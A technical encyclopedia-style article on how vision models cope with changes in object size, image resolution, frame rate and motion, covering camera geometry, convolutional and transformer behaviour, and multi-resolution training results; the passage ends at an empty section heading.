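# Robustness of vision models to changes in object scale and camera speed

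## Object size, frame rate and motion as the camera records them

A vision model is a computer program, almost always a neural network, that takes an image or a video and returns a label, the positions of objects, or an answer in words. It learns from examples, and any set of examples covers only a limited range of object sizes in pixels, camera frame rates and speeds of motion. Robustness to changes in object scale and camera speed is the degree to which a model stays accurate when those ranges change. "Camera speed" covers both the rate at which a camera takes frames and the speed at which the scene moves across the image.

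Object size and frame rate both vary often in practice. *An Analysis of Scale Invariance in Object Detection* (Singh and Davis, 2017) reports that the median object spans 0.554 of the image in ImageNet, a standard photo collection for training classifiers, and 0.106 in COCO, a standard collection for detectors, which locate objects. A network that learns on ImageNet and then moves to COCO therefore has to handle objects about five times smaller relative to the frame. Consumer video typically runs at 24 to 60 frames a second, according to *Rethinking Video with a Universal Event-Based Representation* (2024), and high-speed cameras run far faster.

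### From metres to pixels

The geometry starts from the pinhole camera, an idealised camera with a single small opening and no lens, which *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) uses to derive where a point in the world lands on the image. Light from the two edges of an object crosses at the opening and continues to the image plane behind it. This makes two similar triangles, one outside the camera and one inside, so the image is smaller than the object by the ratio of the focal length to the distance. For a flat object that faces the camera, Touvron, Vedaldi and colleagues (2019), in *Fixing the train-test resolution discrepancy*, write this as

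$$r = \frac{fR}{Z}$$

where R is the width of the object, Z its distance and f the focal length. With f in pixels, r also comes out in pixels. It is the apparent size of the object.

A camera's focal length in pixels can be calculated from two numbers on its data sheet. If the image is N pixels wide and the horizontal field of view is α, then f = N / (2 tan(α/2)). *Integrated Design and Reproducible Feasibility Analysis of a Four-Wheel Rover* (2026) applies this formula to a camera with an image width of 4,608 pixels and a 66-degree field of view, which gives a focal length of about 3,550 pixels. A target 12 inches wide at 50 feet then spans 71 pixels. If the whole image is resized to 1,920 pixels wide, the same target spans 30.

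A camera with a 65-degree horizontal view and an image 1,280 pixels wide has a focal length f of roughly 1,000 pixels. At that focal length, a car 1.8 metres wide spans 1,000 × 1.8 / 20 = 90 pixels at 20 metres and 22.5 pixels at 80 metres. Because width in pixels is inversely proportional to distance, the same change in distance matters far more close up. The car's image shrinks by 30 pixels when the distance increases from 20 to 30 metres, but by only 2.5 pixels from 80 to 90 metres.

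Size and distance enter the formula only as the ratio R/Z, so apparent size alone cannot separate them. *PhyScale* (2026) tests this directly on computer-rendered scenes. In 57 cases an object moved along the ground without changing size, and a method that used only its size in the image reported a size change every time. In 46 other cases size and distance changed together so that apparent size stayed within 5%, and the same method detected none of the changes. Telling a small car from a distant one requires other cues, such as the ground or neighbouring objects.

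### A smaller object, a smaller image and a different crop

"Scale change" can mean at least three different operations. In the first, the object shrinks in the image while its surroundings stay the same, as when a car drives away. Rahman, Yang and colleagues (2025) call this local scaling in *Local Scale Equivariance with Latent Deep Equilibrium Canonicalizer*, and contrast it with global scaling, which changes the number of pixels in the whole image. The third operation is cropping, which changes how much of the frame the object fills but doesn't change the object's pixels unless the crop is then resized.

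The table shows the effect of each operation on the car at 20 metres, in an image 1,280 pixels wide. The last column gives the number of separate brightness measurements that remain across the car, which can differ from the number of pixels the car occupies.

| Operation | Apparent size | Share of image width | Measurements across the car |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90 px | 7% | 90 |
| Car moves to 80 m | 22.5 px | 1.8% | 22.5 |
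| Whole image shrunk to 320 px | 22.5 px | 7% | 22.5 |
| Shrunk to 320 px, then enlarged to 1,280 px | 90 px | 7% | 22.5 |
| Middle 320 px cropped, no resize | 90 px | 28% | 90 |
| Middle 320 px cropped, then enlarged to 1,280 px | 360 px | 28% | 90 |

A common way to simulate a poor camera is to shrink an image and then enlarge it. *LR0.FM* (Pathak, Marjit and colleagues, 2025) tested 66 networks that match pictures to text on images treated this way, and accuracy began to fall once the shrunken image was smaller than 64 × 64 pixels. This treatment removes detail but keeps the framing, so the experiment doesn't test what happens when a car drives away, which also leaves fewer measurements across the car but makes it fill less of the frame.

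The share of the frame that an object fills can affect a model's output even when the object's pixels stay the same. *Beyond Resolution* (2026) tested this by pasting identical object pixels, 256 on the longest side, onto grey canvases from 256 to 1,536 pixels wide. Each image was run through DINOv3-L, a network that turns an image into a list of numbers describing it. The similarity between descriptions of the same object, where 1 means a perfect match, fell to 0.77 at the largest difference in canvas size. Part of that drop may come from the grey background entering the description, and a change in the description does not necessarily produce a wrong label.

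The image that reaches the model, after any resizing, is the one that matters. Many classifiers first resize every image to one fixed size. Touvron and colleagues show that an object's apparent size then depends on its share of the frame and on the input resolution, not on the resolution of the original photo. Random cropping during training also enlarges objects. Commercial vision-language models, which answer questions about images in text, resize images too. *Know When to Zoom* (Vohra and Xu, 2026) reports that a car 20 pixels wide in an 8,000 × 6,000 drone photo is about 6 pixels wide when it reaches Anthropic's Claude.

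### Motion across the image

When the camera turns, every point in the image moves. The formulas in McGill University's *Image motion seen by moving camera* (2009) give the speed at the image centre as f, the focal length in pixels, times the turning rate in radians per second. With f = 1,000, a camera turning at 30 degrees (0.524 radians) per second moves the centre about 524 pixels per second. Points away from the centre move somewhat faster, and 500 pixels to the side the horizontal speed is 25% higher. Distance from the camera has no effect, so a lamp post moves at the same speed as a mountain behind it.

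A camera that moves sideways at T metres a second shifts the image of a point at distance Z by fT/Z pixels a second. At 10 metres a second, with the same f, something 20 metres away moves at 500 pixels a second and something 80 metres away at 125. Apparent size is also inversely proportional to Z, so near objects are both larger and faster in the image. Dividing image speed by apparent size cancels Z, so an object's image shifts by T/R of its own widths each second at any distance.

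A video camera records this continuous motion as separate frames. *Blurry Video Frame Interpolation* (2020) models the process with two independent quantities, exposure and frame rate. Exposure is the time the shutter stays open, and each frame is the average of the light that arrives during it. Frame rate is one divided by the time between shutter openings. Displacement per frame is therefore image speed divided by frame rate, and the length of the motion blur is image speed times exposure.

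When the camera turns at 30 degrees a second, the image moves 524 pixels a second, which is 17.5 pixels per frame at 30 frames a second and 52 pixels per frame at 10. An exposure of 1/60 of a second blurs each point over 8.7 pixels.

Film-makers describe exposure by the shutter angle, which is the exposure time divided by the frame interval, times 360 degrees. *Motion blur and temporal sampling*, a textbook chapter, describes 180 degrees as the convention behind the usual film look. At that setting, a moving object's blur is half as long as its displacement between frames. But the angle can vary. In *Visibility of Motion Blur and Strobing Artefacts in Video*, Selfridge and Noland (2017) kept the frame rate at 100 frames per second, varied only the exposure, and had viewers rate the blur and the stutter.

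Four quantities can thus change separately: frame rate, exposure, the speed of the scene or camera, and playback speed (the ratio of video time to real time). A one-second event that fills four seconds of video is in fourfold slow motion. The examples below show how some of these changes affect video from the turning camera.

| Recording | Displacement per frame | Motion blur |
|---|---|---|
| 30°/s, 30 frames a second, 1/60 s exposure | 17.5 px | 8.7 px |
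| Same recording, only every third frame kept | 52 px | 8.7 px |
| Recorded at 10 frames a second, 1/20 s exposure | 52 px | 26 px |
| Exposure cut to 1/240 s, still 30 frames a second | 17.5 px | 2.2 px |
| Camera turns at 60°/s | 35 px | 17.5 px |
| Recorded at 120 frames a second, 1/240 s exposure, played at 30 | 4.4 px | 2.2 px |

Experimenters often imitate a slow camera by dropping frames. Keeping every third frame, a temporal stride of three, reproduces the large jumps of a 10-frame-per-second camera but not its long smears, as the second and third rows show. The last row is fourfold slow motion. If the scene is motionless, a camera that turns at 7.5 degrees a second and records 30 frames a second with a 1/60 s exposure produces the same jump and smear. A model that receives only the frames, without time stamps, has little information to distinguish the two recordings.

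An exposure cannot last longer than the interval between frames, so a higher frame rate reduces the maximum possible blur, but each halving of the exposure also halves the brightness. In *Real-Time Camera Tracking*, Handa, Newcombe and colleagues built synthetic video to control these effects one at a time, moving a simulated camera along one recorded hand-held path at rates from 20 to 200 frames a second. At 20 frames a second, the picture shifted by up to 260 pixels between frames, in an image 640 pixels wide. With the shutter open for half of each frame interval, blur dominated at 20 frames a second, while at 100 the frames were sharp but dark and noisy.

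One formula in *Hybrid Lie semi-group and cascade structures for the generalized Gaussian derivative model* (2025) gathers the geometric changes. Leaving out changes of viewing direction, a point at position x and time t moves to

$$x' = S_x(x + ut), \qquad t' = S_t\,t$$

Here S_x resizes the image, u adds a constant velocity (a Galilean transformation), and S_t stretches or compresses time. The formula describes continuous video, before the camera samples it at a particular frame rate and exposure.

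### Equivariance and invariance

How should a model's output respond to such a change? It depends on the task. If an image doubles in size, a map that marks which pixels belong to the car should double too, and the label "car" should stay the same. Write Φ for the model, x for its input, and T for a transformation such as resizing. The model is equivariant to T if

$$\Phi(Tx) = T'\,\Phi(x)$$

where T′ is the corresponding transformation of the output. It is invariant if

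$$\Phi(Tx) = \Phi(x)$$

*Covariance properties under natural image transformations for the generalized Gaussian derivative model* (Lindeberg, 2023) uses the term "covariance" for equivariance, following usage in physics. A network can combine equivariance with invariance. Its early layers can be equivariant, so that their outputs for a large and a small car match after resizing, and a last step can then discard the size.

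Both equations are strict equalities, but authors sometimes use the terms more loosely. Jansson and Lindeberg (2021), in *Scale-invariant scale-channel networks*, note that some papers use "scale invariance" to mean only that a model can handle objects of various sizes. Rahman and colleagues reserve "consistency" for approximate versions. In real images the equalities can hold only approximately, because shrinking discards pixels that enlarging cannot restore, and an object that grows may hide its neighbour or extend past the edge of the image. Invariance also does not guarantee accuracy, since a model that answers "car" to every image satisfies the equation.

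### Unfamiliar sizes and missing detail

Suppose a model is trained on cars between 20 and 80 metres away, all recorded with the f = 1,000 camera. Its trained range is 22.5 to 90 pixels. A new car at 40 metres is 45 pixels wide and falls inside that range, while cars at 10 metres (180 pixels) and 160 metres (11 pixels) fall outside it. Because the range is measured in pixels, changing the lens can also put a car outside it. With twice the focal length, a car at 20 metres is 180 pixels wide instead of 90.

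A model may be accurate across the sizes it was trained on only because the training set had enough examples of each. Jansson and Lindeberg therefore train models on objects of one or a few sizes and test whether they still work at other sizes, which they call scale generalisation. They point out that earlier work on scale-invariant networks either skipped this test or ran it over a very narrow range of sizes.

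A drop in accuracy outside the range has two possible causes with different remedies. The input may have lost the detail, in which case no model could recover it, though a model might still predict well from context. Or the detail may be present but the model uses it incorrectly, which is failed generalisation. A useful way to distinguish them is to train a second model at the test size and measure its accuracy.

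Touvron and colleagues report ImageNet accuracy for ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, at several image sizes. A copy trained on 224-pixel images scores 77.0% at that size and 29.4% on 64-pixel images, a loss of 47.6 points. A copy trained on 64-pixel images scores 63.2% on them, so 33.8 of those points come from the mismatch between training and test sizes. Missing detail explains at most the other 13.8, since a better network might get more out of the small images. Accuracy also drops when the test images are larger than the training images, although no detail is missing. The copy trained at 64 pixels falls to 13.0% on 448-pixel images, where a copy trained at 384 scores 78.8%.

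Singh and Davis reached a similar result by shrinking images and enlarging them back to 224 pixels. A network trained on sharp pictures did worse the more the images had been shrunk, and further training on the enlarged, blurry pictures recovered part of the lost performance. In vision-language models, the two causes can arise in different components. *Can't Find Waldo* (2026) distinguishes the performance lost by shrinking an image before the model processes it from a failure in the model's attention, the weights that determine how much each part of the image contributes. When blank regions are added around an unchanged picture, Qwen2-VL-2B, a small vision-language model, spreads its attention over them.

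A camera can faithfully record only motion that repeats at less than half the frame rate. If a wheel's spokes pass a fixed point 28 times a second and the camera records 30 frames a second, each frame catches the next spoke slightly behind the last one's position, and the wheel appears to turn backwards at two spokes a second. Apart from blur, the frames are the same as those of a wheel that really turns backwards at that rate, and no training can teach a model to distinguish identical inputs. Motion blur removes some patterns and preserves others. An 8.7-pixel horizontal smear turns vertical stripes that repeat every 8.7 pixels into flat grey but barely changes much coarser patterns. Because those coarser patterns are still visible in the image, a model that fails on them has failed to generalise.

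## How image networks respond to changed resolution and object size

An image network can misclassify a car that appears at an unfamiliar size, even when the image contains enough detail to identify it. The error comes from how the network processes the image, which differs between the two main designs. A convolutional network such as ResNet-50 slides small filters across the image, while a vision transformer cuts the image into square patches and compares them with one another.

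### Filters match one size

A filter is a small grid of weights. At each position in the image, the network multiplies each weight by the value of the pixel beneath it and adds up the products, so the sum is high where the pixels resemble the filter. *Just a Matter of Scale?* (Altstidl, Nguyen and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a filter that detects a plus sign. The filter responds just as strongly when the sign moves, because the network applies it at every position, but it doesn't detect the sign when it doubles in size, because the network applies the filter at only one size.

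Convolution is equivariant to shifts but not to resizing. For example, suppose a 3 × 3 filter has +1 in the five cells that form a plus and −1 in the four corners, and an image has 1 on a plus sign and 0 elsewhere. Centred on a plus of its own size, the filter gives 5. If the plus is doubled in size, so that each pixel becomes a 2 × 2 block, the filter gives at most 2 anywhere on it. To recognise both plus signs, the network has to learn different filters for them, and it learns those only from training images that contain both sizes.

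Deeper layers apply filters to the outputs of earlier ones, so they respond to larger regions of the image. The region that can affect one value is called that value's receptive field. In ResNet-50 the first filters cover 7 × 7 pixels, and by the end of the first group of layers the receptive field is 35 pixels wide. These widths don't change with the size of the image. A single value at that depth can depend on the whole of a car 22.5 pixels wide, but a car 90 pixels wide doesn't fit in the receptive field, so only later layers can combine its parts.

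### Subsampling can disguise fine patterns

Convolutional networks also shrink the image as they process it, mostly by keeping every second value in each direction. ResNet-50 does this five times, which reduces a 224-pixel image to a 7 × 7 map. A pattern too fine for the remaining values turns into a different, coarser pattern. This effect, called aliasing, also makes a filmed wheel appear to turn backwards.

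When a network drops every second pixel, a fine pattern can become indistinguishable from a coarser one. Suppose the railings of a fence repeat every 6 pixels. After the network drops every second pixel, they repeat every 3 values. From twice as far away, the railings repeat every 3 pixels, and after the same step they again repeat every 3 values. If the railings are symmetrical, the near and far fences can produce identical values. Blurring the image first would remove the fine pattern, but a network's learned filters don't necessarily blur.

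Accuracy also depends on the exact image size in pixels. Touvron and colleagues tested ResNet-50 on image sizes one pixel apart and found that accuracy fluctuated from one size to the next. It dropped at multiples of 32, where the final feature map gains a row and a column, with a large drop just after 256 pixels. They attribute the fluctuation to the image borders, since the filters leave part of the margin unused at some sizes. They used only multiples of 32 for the rest of their experiments.

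### Averages over fewer values

ResNet-50's convolutional layers turn a 224 × 224-pixel image into 2,048 maps of 7 × 7 values, with negative values set to zero. Average pooling then replaces each map with its mean. The last layer, the classifier, therefore always receives 2,048 numbers, and the network accepts images of any size. But image size changes how many values each mean is taken over, which changes how the means are distributed.

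A 64-pixel image produces final maps of only 2 × 2 values, compared with 7 × 7 at 224 pixels. Pooling takes the mean of each map, which is zero only if all 4 values are zero at the smaller size, or all 49 at the larger. If half of all values were zero, independently of one another, this would happen in one of every 16 maps at 64 pixels and one in about 560 trillion at 224. Real values are not independent, but Touvron and colleagues found a change in the same direction. The share of zeros after pooling rose from 0.5% at 224 pixels to 29.8% at 64, while the share of values above 2 rose from 1.2% to 11.9%. At 448 pixels the maps are 14 × 14, and the means are less often zero and less spread out. The classifier learned its weights on the 224-pixel distribution, so both smaller and larger images give it a distribution of values it was not trained on.

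Rescaling the means doesn't restore the lost accuracy. Touvron and colleagues fitted a formula that almost exactly matched the distribution of these means, then used it to map the values at each test size to the 224-pixel distribution. Accuracy at 64 pixels stayed at 29.4%. The individual maps can still carry the wrong information even when the overall distribution matches.

### Patches, positions and attention

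A vision transformer with 16-pixel patches divides a 224-pixel image into 14 × 14 = 196 patches and a 384-pixel image into 24 × 24 = 576. It multiplies the pixels of each patch by learned weights to produce a token, a list of numbers that represents the patch. In the layers that follow, attention compares every token with every other and updates each one with a weighted average of all the tokens. The larger image's 576 tokens need 8.6 times as many comparisons as the smaller image's 196.

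The weights that produce tokens cover a fixed number of pixels, as a filter does. A 90-pixel car spans between five and six patches, and a 22.5-pixel car spans between one and two. A patch may contain only part of a wheel when the car is large, but the wheel, the door and some road when it is small.

Attention by itself does not encode where a patch lies, so the original vision transformer adds to each token a learned list of numbers for its position, called a position embedding. A model trained at 224 pixels has a 14 × 14 table of these embeddings. A 384-pixel image needs a 24 × 24 table, and the usual solution is to stretch the original by interpolation, as if resizing an image. For a 96-pixel image, the table shrinks to 6 × 6.

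The number of tokens also affects attention, because the weights that a token gives to all the others must add up to 1. Suppose one patch scores 5 points higher than every other patch before the softmax. It receives 43% of the weight among 196 patches, but only 21% among 576. This dilution occurs when the frame grows but the object stays the same size. Enlarging the whole image doesn't cause it, because the object's patches multiply as fast as the background's. The effect of the blank borders in *Can't Find Waldo* is consistent with this explanation.

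*ResFormer* (Tian, Wu and colleagues, 2022) gives some evidence on which of these effects matters most. The accuracy of DeiT-S, a small vision transformer trained on ImageNet at 224 pixels, fell from 79.8% at 224 pixels to 17.6% at 96. A version trained at the same resolution, but which computes its positions with smooth functions and small convolutions instead of a learned table, scored 57.8% at 96. The position embeddings therefore seem to cause much of the drop in accuracy on small images, though the added convolutions also mix neighbouring patches and may have helped in other ways.

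### Random crops enlarge objects during training

Touvron and colleagues showed in 2019 that object sizes can differ between training and testing even when both use 224-pixel images. This happens because training software routinely cuts a random rectangle out of each photo, to add variety, and resizes it to the input resolution. At test time, the software takes the centre of the photo instead.

For a square photo H pixels wide and a square crop, let σ be the side of the crop divided by H. The usual software picks the crop's area, σ², uniformly between 8% and 100% of the photo, so σ lies between 0.28 and 1. Resizing the crop to 224 pixels gives an object of original width r the apparent size

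$$r_{\text{train}} = \frac{224}{\sigma H}\,r$$

At test time the software resizes the whole photo to 256 pixels and cuts out the middle 224, so

$$r_{\text{test}} = \frac{256}{H}\,r, \qquad \frac{r_{\text{test}}}{r_{\text{train}}} = \frac{256}{224}\,\sigma$$

Because σ² is uniform, large values of σ are more likely than small ones, and the mean is

$$E[\sigma] = \frac{2}{3}\cdot\frac{\sigma_+^3 - \sigma_-^3}{\sigma_+^2 - \sigma_-^2} \approx 0.71$$

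where σ₋ and σ₊ are the limits, 0.28 and 1. Multiplying by 256/224 gives a mean ratio of about 0.81, which Touvron and colleagues state as 0.80. On average, then, an object in a test image is a fifth smaller than the same object in training. In the extreme case it is only a third as large.

If that explanation is right, larger test images should help. Dividing 224 by 0.80 gives 280 pixels, and ResNet-50 did best at 288 among the sizes that Touvron and colleagues tried. It reached 78.4% accuracy at that size, compared with 77.0% at 224, with no change to the network.

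Touvron and colleagues also ran a control in which every training crop had the same size. Larger test images still helped, but less. For a network trained at 128 pixels, testing at the best size instead of 128 added 2.4 points of accuracy with random crop sizes and 1.6 points with fixed ones. They attribute the effect mainly to the random crops, but the control suggests that a good part of it has another source, perhaps the extra detail in a larger image.

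### Retraining the last layers

Larger test images correct the object sizes but disturb the pooled averages. Touvron and colleagues therefore briefly trained the network again at the test resolution, using the same photos, prepared as they would be for testing. They changed only the classifier and the last batch normalisation layer. Batch normalisation shifts and rescales values using averages collected during training, so retraining the layer updates those averages.

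The table gives ImageNet accuracy for ResNet-50 at six test sizes. The last row is for networks trained from the start at the size they were tested on.

| Network | 64 px | 128 px | 224 px | 288 px | 384 px | 448 px |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained at 224 | 29.4% | 65.4% | 77.0% | 78.4% | 77.7% | 76.6% |
| Same, last layers retrained at test size | 41.7% | 67.7% | 77.1% | 78.6% | 79.0% | 78.4% |
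| Trained at test size | 63.2% | 73.3% | 77.0% | – | 78.2% | – |

On large images, a network trained at 224 pixels and retrained at 384 outperforms one trained at 384 throughout. It also took less time to train, at 152 hours on one processor compared with 349. A network trained at 128 pixels and retrained at 224 reached 77.1% accuracy, about the same as one trained at 224.

At the small image size of 64 pixels, the retraining recovers 12.3 points but still leaves the network 21.5 points behind one trained at that size. The retraining did not change the earlier filters, so most of the mismatch at 64 pixels is probably in those filters rather than in the pooled averages.

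In 2020 Touvron and colleagues applied the method to EfficientNets, a family of convolutional networks of increasing size. Retraining the smallest network, originally trained at 224 pixels, for 320 pixels raised its accuracy from 77.6% to 79.3%. A much larger one, already trained at 600 pixels, improved from 85.2% to 85.3%, which is within the usual variation between training runs. The larger network's accuracy fell by 0.3 points on a second set of test photos collected to match the first.

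### Training at several resolutions

Retraining prepares a network for one new resolution, but a device that switches between resolutions needs a network that handles all of them. In *Resolution Switchable Networks for Runtime Efficient Image Recognition*, Wang, Sun and colleagues (2020) trained a single ResNet-50 on five copies of every image, from 96 to 224 pixels wide. All resolutions shared the network's filters and classifier, but each had its own batch normalisation. In a smaller network, MobileNetV2, separate normalisation raised accuracy by 2.3 percentage points at the lowest resolution and 1.7 at the highest.

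| Test size | Trained at 224 only | Separate network for each size | One network, five sizes | Same, with distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 96 px | 54.9% | 70.7% | 70.2% | 72.7% |
| 128 px | 66.8% | 73.5% | 74.9% | 76.3% |
| 160 px | 72.4% | 75.3% | 76.9% | 77.9% |
| 224 px | 77.1% | 77.1% | 78.9% | 79.3% |

Sharing one network helped at every image size in the table except the smallest, 96 pixels. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the crop mismatch. Objects in 224-pixel training images are too large on average, and adding smaller copies of the images brings the average object size closer to that in the test images. For 96-pixel images, adding larger copies moves the average further away.

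The last column adds distillation, in which a network learns to imitate better predictions, here a weighted average of its own predictions at all five sizes. The average is useful because higher resolution doesn't help with every image. Separately trained copies of ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50, classified 5.2% of the test photos correctly at 96 pixels but wrongly at 192.

To run the network at a resolution between two it was trained on, Wang and colleagues interpolated between the normalisation values for those two resolutions. Accuracy stayed high when they tested resolutions in steps of 16 pixels. They didn't test sizes below 96 or above 224 pixels.

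Tian and colleagues tested vision transformers at resolutions outside the trained range. They trained ResFormer on copies of each image at 128, 160 and 224 pixels, and added a penalty that pushes the network's summary of a smaller copy towards its summary of a larger one.

| Model | Training sizes | 96 px | 128 px | 224 px | 384 px | 512 px | 640 px |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-S | 224 | 17.6% | 67.0% | 79.8% | 78.1% | 72.6% | 63.9% |
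| ResFormer-S | 224 | 57.8% | 71.4% | 80.8% | 80.7% | 77.7% | 73.3% |
| ResFormer-S | 128, 160, 224 | 73.6% | 78.2% | 82.2% | 82.7% | 82.0% | 80.7% |

The model trained at three sizes loses only 1.5 points between 224 and 640 pixels, although 640 is almost three times its largest training size. Its position embedding contributes to this small loss. Tian and colleagues tried other kinds of position embedding in the model, and the results at the training sizes differed by about a point at most. But at large unseen sizes, a stretched table of learned positions did clearly worse than positions computed by convolutions.

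The way sizes are mixed during training also affects accuracy. When each training step used only one of the sizes, the model scored 80.3% at 224 pixels, below the 80.8% from single-size training. When each step included copies of each image at all three sizes, it reached 81.8% even without the penalty. But using three copies roughly triples the data in each step, and the extra computation may explain some of the gain.

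All of these experiments change the input resolution and not the object's share of the frame.

### Patches of variable size

*FlexiViT* (Beyer, Izmailov and colleagues, 2022) changed the size of the patches instead of the image. This alters the number of tokens an object spans without adding or removing pixels. A car 90 pixels wide spans about 11 tokens with 8-pixel patches and about 2 with 48-pixel patches. Ordinary vision transformers lose accuracy rapidly as the patch size moves away from the one they were trained with.

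Some of that loss may be simple arithmetic. A token is a sum of products of pixels and weights. Doubling the width and height of both the patch and its grid of weights gives four times as many products, so the sum becomes about four times as large. Beyer and colleagues derived a correction. Write the patch as a vector x, its weights as w, and the enlargement as multiplication by a matrix B. The new weights should give the enlarged patch Bx the same token value that w gave x, and

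$$\hat{w} = B(B^{\top}B)^{-1}w$$

does this exactly, because

$$(Bx)^{\top}\hat{w} = x^{\top}B^{\top}B(B^{\top}B)^{-1}w = x^{\top}w$$

When the images and weights of a transformer with 8-pixel patches were enlarged together, the correction kept accuracy nearly constant. When both were shrunk, accuracy declined gradually, because shrinking discards pixels. The correction makes a model invariant to enlargement only when the whole image has grown by a known factor, so it can't help with one distant car in an otherwise normal scene.

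Beyer and colleagues trained a single model, FlexiViT, to work with many patch sizes by drawing a size at random for each training step, from 8 to 48 pixels, on images 240 pixels wide. FlexiViT matched ordinary transformers at the patch sizes they had been trained with, 16 and 30 pixels, and performed much better than they did at other sizes.

FlexiViT largely kept its flexibility after further training at one patch size. After fine-tuning on ImageNet with an 8 × 8 grid of patches, it scored 81.8% on that grid and 85.3% on a 24 × 24 grid. Both grids lie within the range of its original training, so this isn't evidence about unfamiliar patch sizes. Across 35 object-detection datasets, choosing a patch size for each dataset gave better results than always using the smallest patches.

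### Encoders that accept native resolution

An encoder turns an image into tokens that other models can use, for example to answer questions about it. Older encoders resize every image to the same square, which distorts wide and tall pictures and shrinks large ones. *Patch n' Pack* (2023) introduced NaViT, a transformer that packs patches from several images into one sequence, so each image can keep its shape and have its own resolution.

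*SigLIP 2* (Tschannen, Gritsenko and colleagues, 2025) combined this idea with FlexiViT's. SigLIP 2 is a family of encoders from Google DeepMind that learn to match images with text. The NaFlex version resizes each image to fit a chosen number of tokens while keeping its proportions almost unchanged. It then stretches a 16 × 16 table of learned positions to the shape of the image. In the last part of training, the number of tokens for each batch was chosen at random from 128, 256, 576, 784 and 1,024.

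The table shows how often two NaFlex models label ImageNet photos correctly without training on ImageNet labels. The 676- and 900-token columns fall between sequence lengths used in training, and 64 tokens is shorter than all of them.

| Model | 64 | 256 | 576 | 676 | 900 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 86 million parameters | 71.2% | 78.5% | 80.0% | 80.1% | 80.3% | 80.4% |
| 400 million parameters | 78.5% | 83.5% | 84.1% | 84.2% | 84.3% | 84.4% |

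NaFlex's accuracy rises smoothly between the sequence lengths it was trained on. Tschannen and colleagues report that it doesn't extrapolate well outside that range, though they don't plot those results. The scores at 64 tokens are inconclusive because a square photo at that length is only 128 × 128 pixels, so missing detail accounts for some of the drop.

The resolution a model needs depends heavily on the image's content. With 64 tokens instead of 1,024, the larger model lost 5.9 points on ImageNet photos, and its success rate at finding a scientific figure from its caption fell from 32.6% to 11.8%.

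Handling several resolutions in one model reduces NaFlex's performance only slightly. Tschannen and colleagues also made a separate SigLIP 2 model for each resolution, and at the larger model size NaFlex came within 0.1 points of those models at both 256 and 1,024 tokens. At the smaller size it was 0.6 to 0.8 points behind, but the separate small models had received extra distillation. To make the separate models, the team took a copy saved at 95% of training, changed the resolution and resumed training. Briefly fine-tuning the finished model, which is closer to what Touvron and colleagues had done, didn't work well for every size.

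DINOv3, an encoder trained without labels, computes positions directly from the coordinates of the patches, so it has no table of positions to stretch (*Vision Transformers Through the Looking Glass*, 2026). Its method, rotary embedding, takes the lists of numbers that attention compares and rotates them by angles that depend on the coordinates, so the comparison reflects how far apart two patches are.

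The patch coordinates run from −1 to 1 across the image at any resolution, so neighbouring patches are 0.14 apart on a 14 × 14 grid and 0.07 apart on a 28 × 28 grid. Training multiplies all coordinates by a random factor between 0.5 and 2 to prepare the model for these changes in spacing. *Scaling Self-Supervised and Cross-Modal Pretraining for Volumetric CT Transformers* (2025) uses the same step on medical scans to make its model robust to changes in resolution and scale.

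To handle changed resolution, models need varied training images as well as better position embeddings. *What DINO saw* (2026) compares variants of DINOv2, the predecessor of DINOv3, including one with no position embeddings. The patch tokens separated an animal's head from its body across input resolutions only when training included several image scales. At high resolutions, the variant without position embeddings gave the least coherent tokens, while those from the original DINOv2 and DINOv3 remained coherent. This evidence comes from visualisations, not accuracy scores.

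DINOv3 also had a short extra stage of training at high resolution, an approach that *DINOv3* (2025) traces to Touvron and colleagues. Such stages are now common. For instance, *Xray-Visual Models* (2026) describes a final stage that raises the resolution from 98 to 448 pixels in five steps.

Whether DINOv3 benefits from larger images depends on the task. Ranzinger, Heinrich and colleagues (2026) compared its scores at several resolutions in *C-RADIOv4 (Tech Report)*. On ADE20K, where a model must label every pixel using its description of each patch, the overlap between predicted and true regions rose from 55.9% at 512 pixels to about 57.8% at 1,536 for the largest DINOv3. But when they used the model's summary of each ImageNet photo to classify it by finding the most similar training photos, DINOv3 did best at around 192 to 256 pixels and got worse above that.

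C-RADIOv4 learns by imitating several other encoders, including DINOv3 and SigLIP 2. In an early version of the method, the model imitated some encoders only on small images and another only on large ones. It learned to produce a different kind of output at each resolution, which Ranzinger and colleagues call mode switching, and its behaviour became inconsistent when the input size changed. Imitating all the encoders at both resolutions solved the problem.

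The current version trains at ten resolutions from 128 to 1,152 pixels. On ADE20K, its larger model scores 55.2 at 512 pixels, 57.0 at 1,024 and 57.7 at 1,536, so it keeps improving beyond its training range. It also nearly matches a DINOv3 model with ten times as many parameters. But 1,536 pixels is only a third more than the largest training size, a much smaller increase than the one from 224 to 640 pixels that ResFormer handled.

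## Tests of pretrained classifiers on smaller and larger objects

To test how well a pretrained classifier recognizes small or large objects in ordinary scenes, researchers need images that differ only in object size. Resizing a whole image is not enough, because it leaves each object's share of the frame unchanged. Photographs that differ only in object size are rare, so researchers create them, but every method of doing so also changes something else.

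### Ways to change object size in a test set

Suppose a photo 224 pixels wide shows a dog 80 pixels wide in the middle of a lawn. The table lists five ways to alter the dog for a test.

| Method | Width of the dog | Other changes |
|---|---|---|
| Shrink the photo to 112 px, then enlarge it to 224 | 80 px | Fine detail disappears |
| Shrink the photo to 112 px and add a border | 40 px | The border is unfamiliar, and the lawn shrinks too |
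| Cut out the dog, shrink it and paste it onto a background | 40 px | Edges and lighting, often also position and setting |
| Render a model of the scene from twice as far away | 40 px | More surroundings come into view, and the picture is artificial |
| Crop the middle 112 px and enlarge them to 224 | 160 px | Surroundings disappear, and the dog looks blurrier |

Shrinking an image and enlarging it again tests only the effect of lost detail. Rendering gives the most control, but a classifier may fail on a rendered dog because it doesn't look like a photographed one.

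These side effects can be large. *VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026) applied 49 kinds of alteration to the images given to 11 vision-language models. The largest drops in accuracy, up to 34 points, came from operations that resample or warp the pixels, although none isolates object size. *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested DINOv2 and CLIP, OpenAI's network for matching images with text, on nine alterations such as compression, blur and fog, none of which resizes the object.

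### Objects pasted onto new backgrounds

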